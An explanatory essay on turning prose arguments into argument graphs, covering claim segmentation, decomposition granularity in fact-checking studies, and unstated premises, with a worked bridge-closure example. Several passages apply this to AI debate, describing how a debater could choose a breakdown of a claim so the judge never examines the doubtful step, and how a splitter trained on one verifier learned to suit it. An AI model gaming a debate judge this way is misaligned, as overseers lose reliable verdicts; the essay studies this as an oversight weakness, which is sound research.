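# Turning prose arguments into graphs: why analysts disagree, and what that means for AI debate

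## What it means to turn a prose argument into a graph

An argument graph is a diagram of a piece of reasoning in which the nodes are claims and the arrows show which claims support or attack others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* entry cites early examples in Richard Whately's 1826 logic textbook and in the evidence charts that Wigmore devised in 1913 for chains of judicial reasoning. Philosophy teachers, policy analysts and linguists draw argument graphs today, and in all three fields, two careful people who start from the same text often produce different graphs.

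AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems, relies on much the same operation. The systems break a disputed claim into smaller claims, and a judge checks only one of them. If careful people can break up the same argument in different ways, so can the systems, and the judge may check a different claim each time.

### The vocabulary

A claim is a statement that someone could accept or dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. "Heavy rain is coming, so you should take an umbrella" has one premise and one conclusion. In longer arguments, the conclusion of one step serves as a premise of the next.

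A plain arrow covers support of any strength, whether the premises guarantee that the conclusion is true or only make it more probable or easier to accept. A claim attacks another claim if the writer presents it as a reason to think the other one false or implausible. An attack can itself be attacked, as when a speaker answers an objection. Both kinds of arrow represent what the writer offers as a reason, good or bad, so a reader who finds the argument hopeless should be able to draw it as well as one who finds it convincing.

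A unit is a stretch of text that an analyst treats as one node. Cacean points out in the Karlsruhe doctoral dissertation *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures* that units and claims are not quite the same. If one analyst marks a clause with its signal word, such as "because", and another leaves that word out, they have marked different units but found the same claim.

Premises are linked if they support the conclusion only together, and independent if each supports it alone. The *Informal Logic* entry gives an example of linked premises: "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer." The argument also needs the premise that George is not very strong, which the speaker leaves unstated. Neither premise rules George out without the other. An argument that leaves a premise or its conclusion unstated, as this one does, is called an enthymeme. The entry's example of independent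 premises is a historian's case that the medieval philosopher William of Sherwood was a master at the University of Paris. The case rests on three separate pieces of evidence, so a reader who rejects one still has the other two as support for the conclusion.

### Who draws argument graphs

Philosophy teachers use the graphs to make students read closely. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a Princeton seminar in which 105 first-year students, over several years, each spent a semester drawing graphs of arguments from professional philosophy. Students grouped claims into one reason when all of them had to be plausible for any of them to support the conclusion, and they put a dashed border around any claim that the text left unstated. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test rose by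 2.6 questions on average, against about half a question for 56 comparison students. The study did not assign students at random, and the comparison students had no training in argument analysis, so the gain may owe as much to the intensive teaching as to the diagrams.

Policy analysts want an overview of a controversy too large to hold in the head. For a study commissioned by the German research ministry, Betz and Cacean mapped the moral arguments for and against research into large-scale technical intervention in the climate (*Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering*, 2012). The central thesis of their map is that research into a given technology should begin immediately. Green arrows mark support and red arrows mark attacks. Analysts can also use the map to check whether a position is consistent. Someone who endorses the research has to reject the direct objections to it, which the red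 arrows identify. If the arrows were drawn differently, the same person would have different objections to answer.

A third use is building corpora, collections of texts in which people have marked the claims and the links between them. Researchers use these to train and test software for argument mining, the automatic detection of arguments. Some corpora come from online discussions. *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (2026) reduces several existing collections to units joined by support and attack arrows, and counts roughly four supports for every attack in a conversation. Other corpora serve public administration as well as research. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators split citizens' answers to a public consultation into units, one for each idea, and a generative AI system then rewrites each unit. The annotators' instructions include a warning that the same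 words can play different roles depending on context.

Disagreement is a bigger problem for corpus builders than for the other two groups. A teacher can have a class discuss two rival graphs, but training software requires a definite answer. Some projects therefore check for disagreement early. The *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, require an arbitrator to compare how two annotators have divided a judgment into segments before either marks any links. If the two versions differ by more than 10 per cent, both annotators divide the text again.

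*Disagreement in Argumentation Annotation* (Lindahl, 2024) describes how eight annotators marked the argumentation in a short Swedish forum post about whether a three-year-old should feel grateful to a parent who has moved in with the child. Four marked the same passage, one marked the whole post, two found two arguments each but divided them at different places, and one found no argument at all. Three of the annotators who had marked identical words summarised them differently. One wrote that the child had nothing to be grateful for, another that the child was too small to understand the sacrifice. Lindahl concludes that much of the disagreement in the two corpora she studied comes from texts that allow several readings, and that mistakes often explain little of it.

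### One passage, two graphs

A smaller and tidier case makes it easier to see where such differences come from. Suppose a local newspaper prints this:

> The bridge should be closed to lorries. Inspectors found cracks in two main beams, and the last full repair was in 1988. The detour takes only ten minutes.

Nearly all readers will take the first sentence as the conclusion and the rest as reasons for it, even though no "because" or "therefore" marks how the sentences are related.

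Analyst A finds three reasons to close the bridge to lorries: the cracks, the age of the last full repair, and the short detour. A's graph has four nodes, one for the conclusion and one for each reason, with a support arrow from each reason to the conclusion. The reasons are independent, so each supports the conclusion without the others. Everything in the graph comes straight from the passage.

Analyst B keeps the second sentence whole. On B's reading, the cracks worry the writer partly because nobody has fully repaired the bridge since 1988, so the two facts form one reason. To explain what that reason is supposed to show, B adds a claim the writer left unstated, that the beams may fail under heavy loads. The joint reason supports this claim, which in turn supports closing the bridge.

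The detour puzzles B. A short detour is hardly a reason to close a bridge. If it were, there would be some reason to close every bridge with another one nearby. The detour makes better sense as a reply to the complaint that closure would delay lorry drivers too much. So B adds that complaint as a node and draws two attack arrows, one from the complaint to the conclusion and one from the detour to the complaint. B's graph has five nodes, two of which are not in the text, along with two support arrows and two attack arrows.

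Both graphs are defensible. A can say that B added claims the writer didn't make, including an objection that nobody raised. B can reply that A copied out the sentences without explaining why cracks in a beam should matter to a lorry driver. A can also defend its treatment of the detour, because people deciding whether to do something commonly count it as a reason in favour that the drawback is small.

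The choice of graph affects how much support the conclusion loses when a premise fails. Suppose the inspectors withdraw their report because the cracks turn out to be only in the paint. On A's graph, the conclusion loses one of its three reasons. On B's graph, it loses all its support, because the joint reason is now false and the detour only answered an objection. If instead the cracks are real but the detour takes forty minutes, A again removes one of the three reasons, while B removes none but has an unanswered objection.

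### Three kinds of underdetermination

Cacean calls this hermeneutical underdetermination ("hermeneutical" means "related to interpretation"). It arises when analysts' rules and definitions allow more than one reading, so that two people can follow all of them correctly and still produce different graphs. Cacean sorts the resulting differences into three kinds, according to the part of the graph they affect.

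*Node ambiguity* concerns whether a stretch of text belongs in the graph, and in what role. An analyst could reasonably read "the last full repair was in 1988" as background and leave it out. A and B both include the repair date, but they disagree about the detour, which A treats as a reason and B as a reply to an objection. The two claims that B added do not quite fit Cacean's definition of node ambiguity, which is about what analysts do with segments of text, because no segment of the passage corresponds to them. They have a similar effect on the graph, though, since they add nodes that A does not have.

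*Underdetermination of granularity* (Cacean's word is "granularisation") concerns how many claims an analyst divides a stretch of text into. For example, A splits the second sentence of the bridge passage at the "and", while B keeps it whole. Cacean uses the same heading for a related case, in which two analysts may agree on every individual premise but group the premises differently, so that one counts a single argument where the other counts two. Someone who kept the cracks and the repair date as separate nodes but treated them as linked premises would differ from A in this way.

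*Relation ambiguity* concerns the arrows. Analysts may disagree about whether an arrow exists, whether it means support or attack, or which nodes it connects. A and B disagree about the detour in the last two ways, because A draws a support arrow to the conclusion while B draws an attack arrow to the unstated complaint.

The detour has now appeared under two headings, and this kind of overlap is typical. B's one decision about what the writer was doing with that sentence changed the role of a node, added another node, and altered both the type and the target of an arrow. Someone who compared the two graphs item by item would count several disagreements where there was only one. Conversely, two analysts who understand a text quite differently may happen to draw the same boxes and arrows, much as Lindahl's annotators marked the same words and understood them differently.

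Better definitions can narrow the room for interpretation, though Cacean argues that no theory of argument will close it altogether.

### What AI debate adds

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed AI debate for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each trying to win over a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. (Some researchers also use "debate" for groups of models that discuss a question and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two, and only the version with a judge matters here.) The full case for an answer may be a tree of points and counterpoints far too large for anyone to read, so the debaters follow a single branch and, in the words of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), "zoom-in on a small fraction" of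 the argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version, in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller supporting claims, called subclaims. The other debater then picks a subclaim to dispute, unless it can show that the breakdown is too sensitive to small errors. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim, a step called recursion, until they reach one simple enough for a human judge, who rules on that subclaim alone.

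A debater who breaks a claim into subclaims is doing what A and B did to the newspaper passage, except that the judge will never see most of the result. Suppose a debater argues for closing the bridge to lorries and breaks the claim up as A did. The opponent can then challenge the subclaim about the cracks, the repair date or the detour. If all three are true and on public record, the judge will confirm whichever one the opponent picks, and the case for closure will win. Yet the doubtful part of the argument may be whether cracks of that kind make the beams likely to fail under a lorry. An opponent could challenge this directly in B's breakdown, which includes the subclaim that the beams may fail, but A's has no such subclaim, so the judge never considers the question.

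Debate protocols have some protection against this. Li and colleagues require that correct answers to the subclaims yield the correct answer to the original claim, and that people can easily verify this. A's breakdown might fail that test if somebody notices the missing step. But more than one breakdown can meet the requirement, and the debater who chooses among them is trying to win. If that choice decides which subclaim reaches the judge, the same claim, supported by the same facts, could win or lose depending on the breakdown.

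## Cutting the text into claims

Analysts A and B drew different graphs partly because they disagreed about whether to cut the second sentence of the bridge passage at "and". Large annotation projects can't leave such choices to each annotator, so they define in advance what can count as a unit. Some allow only whole sentences. Others let annotators cut between clauses, or mark any stretch of text, called a free span.

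### Sentences, clauses and free spans

Sentences are the easiest units to agree on, because software can find where they end, but they often contain more than one claim. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) used software to split 500 Chinese answers from a language model into sentences, and annotators then split the factual sentences into claims. The 2,484 factual sentences yielded 4,956 claims, about two each.

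A sentence that holds both a premise and its conclusion is the worst case for an argument graph. "Close the bridge, because its beams are cracked" is a complete argument, but an annotator who may mark only whole sentences has to put it in a single node. The graph then doesn't show that the premise supports the conclusion.

Cutting by clause avoids this. A connective such as "because" or "so" usually marks a good place to cut, and the analyst can drop it, since the arrow will represent it. Subordinate clauses need more care. In "The bridge, which carries the ring road, is unsafe", the middle clause makes a second claim that can have its own node. In "The bridge that carries the ring road is unsafe", the clause only identifies the bridge, so it has to stay in the sentence.

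Grammar alone is a poor guide to such cases. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested a program that pulls each predicate out of a sentence together with the nouns that belong to it. A language model then turns the results into readable English. From a sentence about the bachelor's and master's degrees of the mathematician John Nash, the program produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". A mention of civil rights became "Rights are civil". Overall, the original sentences supported only 86 per cent of the statements the program extracted from them.

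Reported speech raises a different problem. Suppose the newspaper had written "Engineers call the bridge a disgrace". The claim could be that the bridge is a disgrace or only that engineers call it one. The instructions in *TriQua* (2026), a method for checking the factual accuracy of text, require the second reading. If a text says that critics described a film as thrilling, the fact to check is that they expressed a positive view. That suits a fact-checker, who can look up the reviews. An argument analyst will often want two nodes, one for the claim that engineers call the bridge a disgrace and one for the claim that it is a disgrace, because the writer may be using the first to support the second.

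Writers also return to a point after moving on to something else, so a point can't always be captured in one unbroken stretch of text. In *The GDN-CC Dataset*, which covers French citizens' answers to a public consultation, annotators could join passages from different places into one unit and leave out some of the text. The rewriting step then added whatever context the unit needed to make sense by itself, and an annotator corrected the result. These units are larger than the nodes of an argument graph, since one unit can contain both a proposal and the reason for it.

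Letting annotators mark passages of any length leaves the most to their judgment. In *Annotating Multiparty Discourse*, Wacholder, Muresan and colleagues (2014) asked five graduate students to read the first 100 comments on each of five blog posts and mark every passage, from a single word to a whole comment, that responded to something an earlier writer had said. Even after about eight hours of training each, the students' averages ranged from 66.8 to 109.4 passages per thread. The same two students marked the most passages in all five threads, which looks more like habit than chance. Wacholder and colleagues call people who treat a stretch of text as one unit "lumpers" and people who find two or more units in it "splitters". They acknowledge that uneven training may explain some of the difference in counts.

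One exchange from those threads suggests that no fixed unit size would work. A commenter announces a switch from the iPhone to an Android phone because the AT&T contract has become unbearable. One person replies "I am going to switch too", which responds only to the decision. Another objects that nobody needs to give up the phone to escape the contract, which responds to both the decision and the reason. An analyst would need to cut the sentence at "because" to show what the first reply responds to, but keep it whole for the second.

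### One passage at three levels

The bridge passage gives three, four or eight nodes, depending on how finely an analyst cuts it.

| Level | Nodes | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 3 | The bridge should be closed to lorries. / Inspectors found cracks in two main beams, and the last full repair was in 1988. / The detour takes only ten minutes. |
| Clause | 4 | As above, with the second sentence cut at "and". |
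| Atomic claim | 8 | The bridge should be closed to lorries. / Inspectors found cracks in beams of the bridge. / The cracked beams number two. / The cracked beams are main beams. / The bridge has had a full repair. / The last full repair was in 1988. / There is a detour. / The detour takes ten minutes. |

B's graph starts from the three sentences, and A's from the four clauses. The eight-node version is closer to what fact-checking software produces, and it would make an odd argument graph. "The cracked beams number two" is not a reason to close anything until a reader combines it with the claim about the cracks. The eight-node version also drops the word "only" from the claim about the detour, and that word was B's best clue that the sentence answers a complaint about delay.

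Eight isn't strictly the right count either, because someone could drop "There is a detour" as too obvious to list, or add that the inspectors examined the bridge.

### What makes a claim atomic

Fact-checkers want small claims because checking an answer as one unit, as *CLAIR-Fin* (2026) puts it, "lets an unsupported figure hide inside a well-supported narrative". *CLAIR-Fin*, a system for answering questions about financial documents, first breaks the answer into atomic claims so that each figure is checked separately.

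Zhang and colleagues define an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact that describes either a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. The claim must also keep enough information to match the original, be worth verifying, and make sense without the surrounding text. They say researchers have long disagreed about what "atomic" means.

The part about properties and relationships goes back to Bertrand Russell. According to Wanner and colleagues, Russell held in his 1918 lectures on logical atomism that atomic facts are properties of individuals or relations between them, and that all other facts are composed of these. "The beam is cracked" ascribes a property, and "The beam supports the roadway" states a relation. Wanner and colleagues combine this with neo-Davidsonian analysis, a technique from linguistics that treats events as individuals too. "Engineers repaired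 the bridge in 1988" then splits into four statements: there was a repair, engineers carried it out, the bridge was what they repaired, and it happened in 1988.

Russell used "atomic facts" to mean conditions in the world that make statements true or false. Fact-checking researchers use the phrase for the statements themselves, written in ordinary language. But the wording of a sentence doesn't reliably show whether it can be split into smaller claims. "Smith is a bachelor" seems to ascribe one property to Smith, but it means that he is a man and that he is unmarried.

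Ludwig Wittgenstein had a similar theory of elementary propositions and later abandoned it, partly because of colours. The theory required elementary propositions to be independent of each other. "This patch is red all over" seems as simple as a statement can be, but if it is true, "This patch is green all over" must be false. Wanner and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping that requirement and asking only that the original sentence really claims each piece. That is a sensible rule for rejecting bad pieces, but analysts can't use it to decide when to stop cutting.

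In practice, people and methods stop splitting at different points. Wanner and colleagues ran several splitting methods on a sentence about the death of Alfred Hitchcock on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California. None of them separated the day from the month and the year, and none produced the bare claim that Hitchcock had died. Only one separated "suspenseful" from "thrilling" in the description of his films. Zhang and colleagues' test is that an atomic claim can't be split without losing meaning. That doesn't settle such cases, because people can disagree about whether the two adjectives mean more together than they do separately.

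Claims that people have marked as atomic can also be divisible. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, started from claims that human annotators had already reduced to single facts, such as "The String is a collection of poetry". They then had GPT-3.5 split these again, into "String exists", "String is a collection" and "The collection is composed of poetry". They define a piece of atomic information as an utterance that conveys "a single nontrivial fact". The word "nontrivial" rules out "String exists", but whether a fact is nontrivial depends on what the reader already knows and wants to find out.

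The other requirements can conflict with indivisibility. In an example from *DnDScore* (2024), a model splits a sentence about an actor and gets "He gained recognition in the mid-1990s", which is useless alone because "he" could be anybody. A second step rewrites it as "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland, gained recognition in the mid-1990s". This version makes sense without its context, but it is no longer one fact because it adds that Neeson is an actor and from Northern Ireland.

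Requiring claims to be verifiable does the most damage when the text is an argument. Zhang and colleagues' annotators set opinions and instructions aside before splitting the text. That rule would exclude "The bridge should be closed to lorries", which is the passage's conclusion. The French consultation would lose its proposals for action, which make up 57.9 per cent of the passages that annotators marked in *The GDN-CC Dataset*.

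The more recent *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that claims be indivisible and instead requires each piece to have the level of detail that suits the verifier, the model that judges whether evidence supports a claim. The same sentence can therefore be atomic for one verifier and too coarse for another. This is probably the most realistic of the definitions, but it offers little to an analyst looking for the one correct set of claims in a text.

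### Splits that lose meaning

Conditionals show most clearly how a cut can go wrong. Cutting "If the cracks spread, the council should close the bridge" at the comma produces two claims the writer never made: that the cracks will spread, and that the council should close the bridge as things stand.

Comparisons are nearly as easy to lose. Splitting "The detour takes less time than the queue for the bridge" into "The detour is short" and "The queue is long" changes the meaning. If the detour takes forty minutes and the queue an hour, the comparison is true but "The detour is short" is doubtful. *QuanTemp* (2024), a collection of numerical claims for testing fact-checkers, reports that comparisons are hard to check because the checker has to look up the quantities separately and then reason about them together. If the split drops the comparison, the checker won't know to consider the quantities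 together.

Magomere and colleagues therefore tell the people who grade their splits that the pieces must preserve any causal, temporal, comparative or conditional relationship in the original sentence, and any attribution of a statement to someone. "James was born in 1998" has to stay whole, and splitting it into "James was born" and "1998 exists" fails.

An argument analyst can relax this rule for "because". If a fact-checker splits "The bridge is unsafe because its beams are cracked" at "because", the result is two separate statements with no record that one explains the other. An analyst can make the same split and record the connection by drawing an arrow between the two nodes. A support arrow can't replace "if", because the writer asserts neither half of a conditional, so a conditional has to remain a single node in an argument graph too.

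Software also loses meaning by splitting sentences badly. Magomere and colleagues give the example of a sentence that states Harrison Ford's date and place of birth and names his parents, a former radio actress and an advertising executive. One splitting method returned the false claim that Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy. Another returned many near-duplicates, along with "July is a month". The original sentence was correct, but the verifier rejected it when given either set of claims.

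Such failures may be rarer in careful recent systems. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, examined how its system had split 120 randomly chosen passages and found problems in 11. In five the meaning had shifted slightly, in three the split was incomplete, in two a pronoun or similar word had lost its referent, and in one the claims were uninformative. Correcting the faulty splits by hand and rerunning the checks changed the scores of those passages by 0.07 on average. But these were explanatory answers, with few of the conditionals and concessions that are common in policy arguments.

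### What splitting does to fact-checking

The best measurements of how granularity affects a verdict come from automated fact-checking, but these studies split factual statements, not inferences. CLAIR-Fin's claims, for example, "have no dependency structure", which means that no claim serves as a reason for another. A biography is true if every fact in it is true, so a checker can verify the facts one at a time and add up the results. In an argument such as the bridge passage, every premise could be true and the conclusion could still fail to follow. The studies can therefore show that the way a text is cut changes its verdict, but not how well a verifier would judge the steps between claims.

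In the usual procedure, a language model splits the text into pieces, a search finds evidence for each piece, a verifier judges each piece against its evidence, and a rule combines the judgements. Under the strictest rule, the text passes only if every piece passes.

If a text passes only when every piece passes, the number of pieces matters even when the splits are faultless. Lu and colleagues give a two-sentence text about the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini that four methods cut into 2, 7, 8 and 11 pieces. Suppose the text is true and a verifier has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each piece. The text then passes 90 per cent of the time when cut into two pieces, but 57 per cent of the time when cut into eleven.

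Researchers noticed the problem soon after the method caught on. Wanner and colleagues scored existing biographies that 12 language models had each written about the same 500 people. They used FActScore, a 2023 measure that gives the percentage of claims that an outside source supports. The scores changed with the splitting method, although the biographies and the source stayed the same. On average, the method based on Russell produced 42.3 claims per biography that the biography itself supported, and the coarsest method produced 20.0. Wanner and colleagues prefer the method with the highest count, but a method can also raise its count by listing trivial claims.

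Early results conflicted on whether splitting improves the verdicts. *QuanTemp* found that splitting raised scores on numerical claims by 31.6 per cent, though some splits were too fine and others too coarse. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller specialised checkers, but it made checking two to four times as expensive.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, offered an explanation. Splitting gives the verifier easier questions, but it also adds errors, both from bad cuts and from the extra searches for evidence. They write the net effect roughly as follows:

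gain = A(pieces) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here A is the verifier's accuracy on claims of a given complexity, E is the combined error from splitting and from all the searches, and e is the error from a single search. In an invented example, E is 0.15 and e is 0.05. Splitting then raises overall accuracy by 11 percentage points for a weak verifier that is right on 60 per cent of whole claims and 80 per cent of pieces, but lowers it by about 6 points for a strong verifier that is right on 90 per cent of whole claims and 93 per cent of pieces.

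The experiments mostly fit the formula. On claims from Wikipedia, the finest splitting method raised a weak verifier's balanced accuracy from 54.8 to 56.9 per cent and lowered a stronger one's from 80.0 to 71.1. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50.) But Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two error terms separately, so the formula is still a sketch that hasn't been fully tested.

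Their most telling experiment varied the length of the text and the number of pieces independently. They joined between one and nine claims from a chatbot's answers into one text and had GPT-4o cut each text into an exact number of pieces. They scored the verdicts with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. For texts of one claim, F1 fell from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For texts of nine claims, it was 0.62 with no splitting, peaked at 0.73 with six pieces, and fell back to 0.62 with nine.

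Later work has found further conditions on when splitting helps. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 on one collection of claims when each piece came with its own matching evidence. When every piece came with the same evidence for the whole claim, the benefit almost disappeared, and on another collection F1 fell by about 0.07. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) attributes a drop in performance on numerical claims to subquestions about side issues, which led the model's reasoning away from the fact it was supposed to check.

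### The best size depends on the verifier

Lu and colleagues asked whether one level of detail is best for every verifier. They define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of single facts in it, so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0, a claim with two has 1, and a claim with four has 2. Somewhat confusingly, a higher number means a *less* atomic claim.

The researchers took single-fact claims (level 0) from biographies by ChatGPT and the search service PerplexityAI. They merged these in pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on up to level 4, where a claim contains sixteen facts. The near-empty statements about *The String* belong to level −1. The researchers gave claims at all six levels to three language models, testing each model separately with retrieved evidence, with a few worked examples, and with no help.

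As their main measure they used the verifier's confidence, the gap between the probability it gives to "true" and the probability it gives to "false". A verifier that puts 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other has a confidence of 0.8. Confidence needs no answer key, and across their conditions it tracked accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.88. It peaked at different levels for different verifiers:

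| Verifier | Help | Best level | Facts per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Retrieved evidence | 0 | 1 |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | Retrieved evidence | 1 | 2 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters, trained for the task | Retrieved evidence | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | None | 2 | 4 |

The first and last rows are the same model, and removing its evidence moved its best level from one fact to four. All these models are small by current standards, so we can infer little about today's best systems from the particular levels, but the result counts against the idea that smaller pieces are always easier to judge.

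Lu and colleagues then trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim again. It earned a reward whenever the verifier was more confident about the pieces than about the claim they came from. On average, it raised the verifier's confidence by 0.07 compared with existing splitting methods. The 0.12 gain in accuracy reported in the paper's summary comes only from the PerplexityAI claims at levels 1 and 2.

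Lu and colleagues describe the change in accuracy on the ChatGPT claims as negligible, but in their detailed results for level 2 with retrieved evidence, the trained program reached an accuracy of only 0.65, while its rivals scored between 0.81 and 0.89. The strict combining rule may be the reason. When the verifier worked from examples, four rival splitters all scored exactly 0.835 on these claims, as one would expect if the verifier rejected nearly every claim, however it was cut. A program that splits less gives the verifier fewer chances to reject, so it would do better where most claims are true and worse where most are false. If so, part of the measured benefit of the "right" granularity comes from a change in how readily the system accepts claims.

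### Training a model to split well

Magomere and colleagues tried to train a model to split sentences into good claims that also lead a verifier to correct verdicts. For each sentence, the model finds the part that someone could verify, rewrites that part to make sense alone, lists the relationships that the split must preserve, and then splits it. Training rewarded the model for correct formatting, for splits that led the verifier to the right answer, and for claims that passed a quality checklist applied by another language model.

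The trained model averaged an F1 of 71.75 out of 100 across six test settings, with about 8 pieces per text. The FActScore splitter cut texts into about 23 pieces and scored 65.51. Lu and colleagues' program produced fewer than 2 pieces and scored 65.91, but it ran with a different verifier, so its score is not directly comparable. A 2024 splitting method that also produced about 8 pieces came within two points of the trained model, so most of that model's advantage seems to come from avoiding very few or very many pieces.

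On long chatbot answers, very coarse splitting let most of the unsupported answers through. Lu and colleagues' program led to the right verdict for 94 per cent of the supported answers but caught only 8 per cent of the unsupported ones. An unsupported answer usually mixes true and false statements, and if nobody separates them, the search is less likely to find evidence against the false ones. Magomere and colleagues' model caught half of the unsupported answers but approved only 61 per cent of the supported ones.

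They also trained a version without the checklist, rewarding it only for format and for the verifier's success. This version learned to split the text less. Its F1 rose from 67.46 to 72.71 on biographies like those in its training data, but fell from 68.57 to 64.94 on general-knowledge answers. The splitter had adapted to one verifier's strengths on one kind of text. A debater who breaks up a claim has a similar incentive to split it in a way that suits the judge.

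The remaining errors had more than one cause. One sentence said that Frederick Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons and received three high honours there. The model left it whole, and the verifier approved it on evidence that Taylor was a Fellow of the College and had received the honours, though none of that evidence showed that he had studied there. Splitting the sentence would have isolated the claim about attendance and made the missing evidence easier to notice.

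Splitting the text more finely did not help with a sentence that described the footballer Mauro Icardi as a striker at the Turkish club Galatasaray, on loan from Paris Saint-Germain "and the Argentina national team". The model split it into three claims, one of which was that Icardi was on loan from the Argentina national team. National teams don't lend out players, and Magomere and colleagues attribute the error to the verifier's lack of this knowledge. But the writer may well have meant that Icardi plays for Galatasaray *and* for Argentina. Splitting the sentence required attaching the last few words to something, and this step produced the absurd reading before the verifier received any claims.

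## Supplying the premises the author left unstated

Most arguments rely on claims the writer left unstated, which an analyst can't find just by dividing up the text. Analyst A added no claims to the bridge passage, but Analyst B added two: that the beams may fail under heavy loads, and that closing the bridge would delay lorry drivers too much.

Writers usually leave a premise out because readers already accept it and would find it tedious. But an omission can also protect a doubtful claim from scrutiny. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes a study of Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly let contestable claims pass when the slogans only implied them. When pilot versions stated the same claims openly, voters found them implausible. So analysts have good reason to write down the missing premises, if they can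 identify them.

### What "enthymeme" means

The use of "enthymeme" for an argument with a missing part goes back to a line in Aristotle's *Prior Analytics* about an incomplete syllogism, though Aristotle may not have meant this. (A syllogism is an argument such as "All men are mortal, and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal".) According to Pastor and Oostdijk, Myles Burnyeat argued in 1994 that early commentators may have altered the line, and that Aristotle had in mind arguments suited to an audience more than formal deductions. Cacean similarly describes Aristotle's enthymeme as a syllogism from likelihoods and signs, and traces the idea of an incomplete syllogism to the Stoics.

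Logic notes from Lander University quote an example of the rhetorical kind from the seventeenth-century scholar Henry Aldrich: most men who envy also hate, this man envies, so he probably hates. Even with every premise stated, the conclusion is only probable.

Aristotle knew that speakers omit premises. *Enthymematic Arguments* (Hitchcock, 1985) cites a passage of the *Rhetoric* about orators who leave out what everybody knows. To show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown as its prize, an orator need only say that he won at the Olympic games, because everybody knows that the prize there is a crown. Scholars disagree about whether the omission is what makes such an argument an enthymeme.

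If an enthymeme is an unfinished proof, the analyst has to find the part that completes it. But if it is an argument from likelihoods, it may already be complete. Cracks in a beam, for example, can make it reasonable to close a bridge without proving that it should be closed.

### Why validity cannot choose the premise

An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Deductivists hold that every good argument is valid, so they add premises to an enthymeme (an argument with unstated premises) until it becomes valid. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier (1987) objects that it is far too easy to make an argument valid this way.

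An analyst can make any argument's premises entail its conclusion by adding the premise "if P, then c", where P is the stated premises joined into a single statement and c is the conclusion. Hitchcock calls this added premise the argument's associated conditional. It works even for the argument that Ulan Bator is the capital of Mongolia because two plus two equals four.

For the bridge passage, the associated conditional is "If inspectors found cracks in two main beams, the last full repair was in 1988 and the detour takes only ten minutes, then the bridge should be closed to lorries." Judging this premise requires judging whether the three facts justify the closure, which was the original question.

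The associated conditional has countless rivals, because any statement that entails it will also make the argument valid. The conclusion itself is one of them. It would be natural to pick the most plausible candidate, but that leads straight back to the associated conditional:

1. Suppose some other premise, q, fills the gap, so that P and q together entail c.
2. Then whenever q is true, c must be true if P is. In other words, q entails "if P, then c".
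3. A statement can't be more plausible than something it entails, because it is true only if that other statement is true as well.
4. So no premise that fills the gap is more plausible than the associated conditional.

Cacean concludes that the usual criteria lead analysts to choose a premise that explains nothing. The same reasoning distorts how an analyst groups reasons. "If the beams are cracked, the bridge should close" entails "If the beams are cracked and the detour is short, the bridge should close", but not the other way round. The longer conditional is therefore at least as plausible as the shorter one, so an analyst guided by plausibility alone would never have grounds to treat A's three reasons as separate.

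### Looking for a general rule

Hitchcock proposes that an enthymeme depends on a general rule, and argues for this from the way people criticise arguments. Take "Depo-Provera is safe, because it is an effective contraceptive". This is a bad argument even if Depo-Provera is effective and safe. A critic can show this by citing the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that was effective but unsafe. That counterexample is relevant because the argument relies on a rule that effective contraceptives are safe, and not only on a conditional about Depo-Provera.

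The analyst finds the rule by taking the associated conditional and replacing an expression shared by the premise and the conclusion with "any". "Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal" yields the rule that any man is mortal.

The method also recovers missing premises about particular things. Suppose someone says that Depo-Provera is safe because any drug that has passed every stage of US testing is safe. The repeated expression is now "safe", and the generalisation is that Depo-Provera has every property that all fully tested drugs share. Being fully tested is one of those properties, so this amounts to saying that Depo-Provera has passed every stage of testing, which is the premise most people would supply.

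Applying the method to the cracks in the bridge passage gives "Any bridge with cracks in two main beams should be closed to lorries". This improves on the associated conditional because an engineer can look for counterexamples, such as a bridge whose cracks are too shallow to matter. Applying it to the detour gives "Any bridge with a ten-minute detour should be closed to lorries". That rule is absurd, which supports B's view that the sentence about the detour answers a complaint. But the method doesn't determine which facts an analyst should group together. If the analyst treats all three facts as one reason, the result is a rule about cracked, long-unrepaired bridges with short detours, which isn't absurd.

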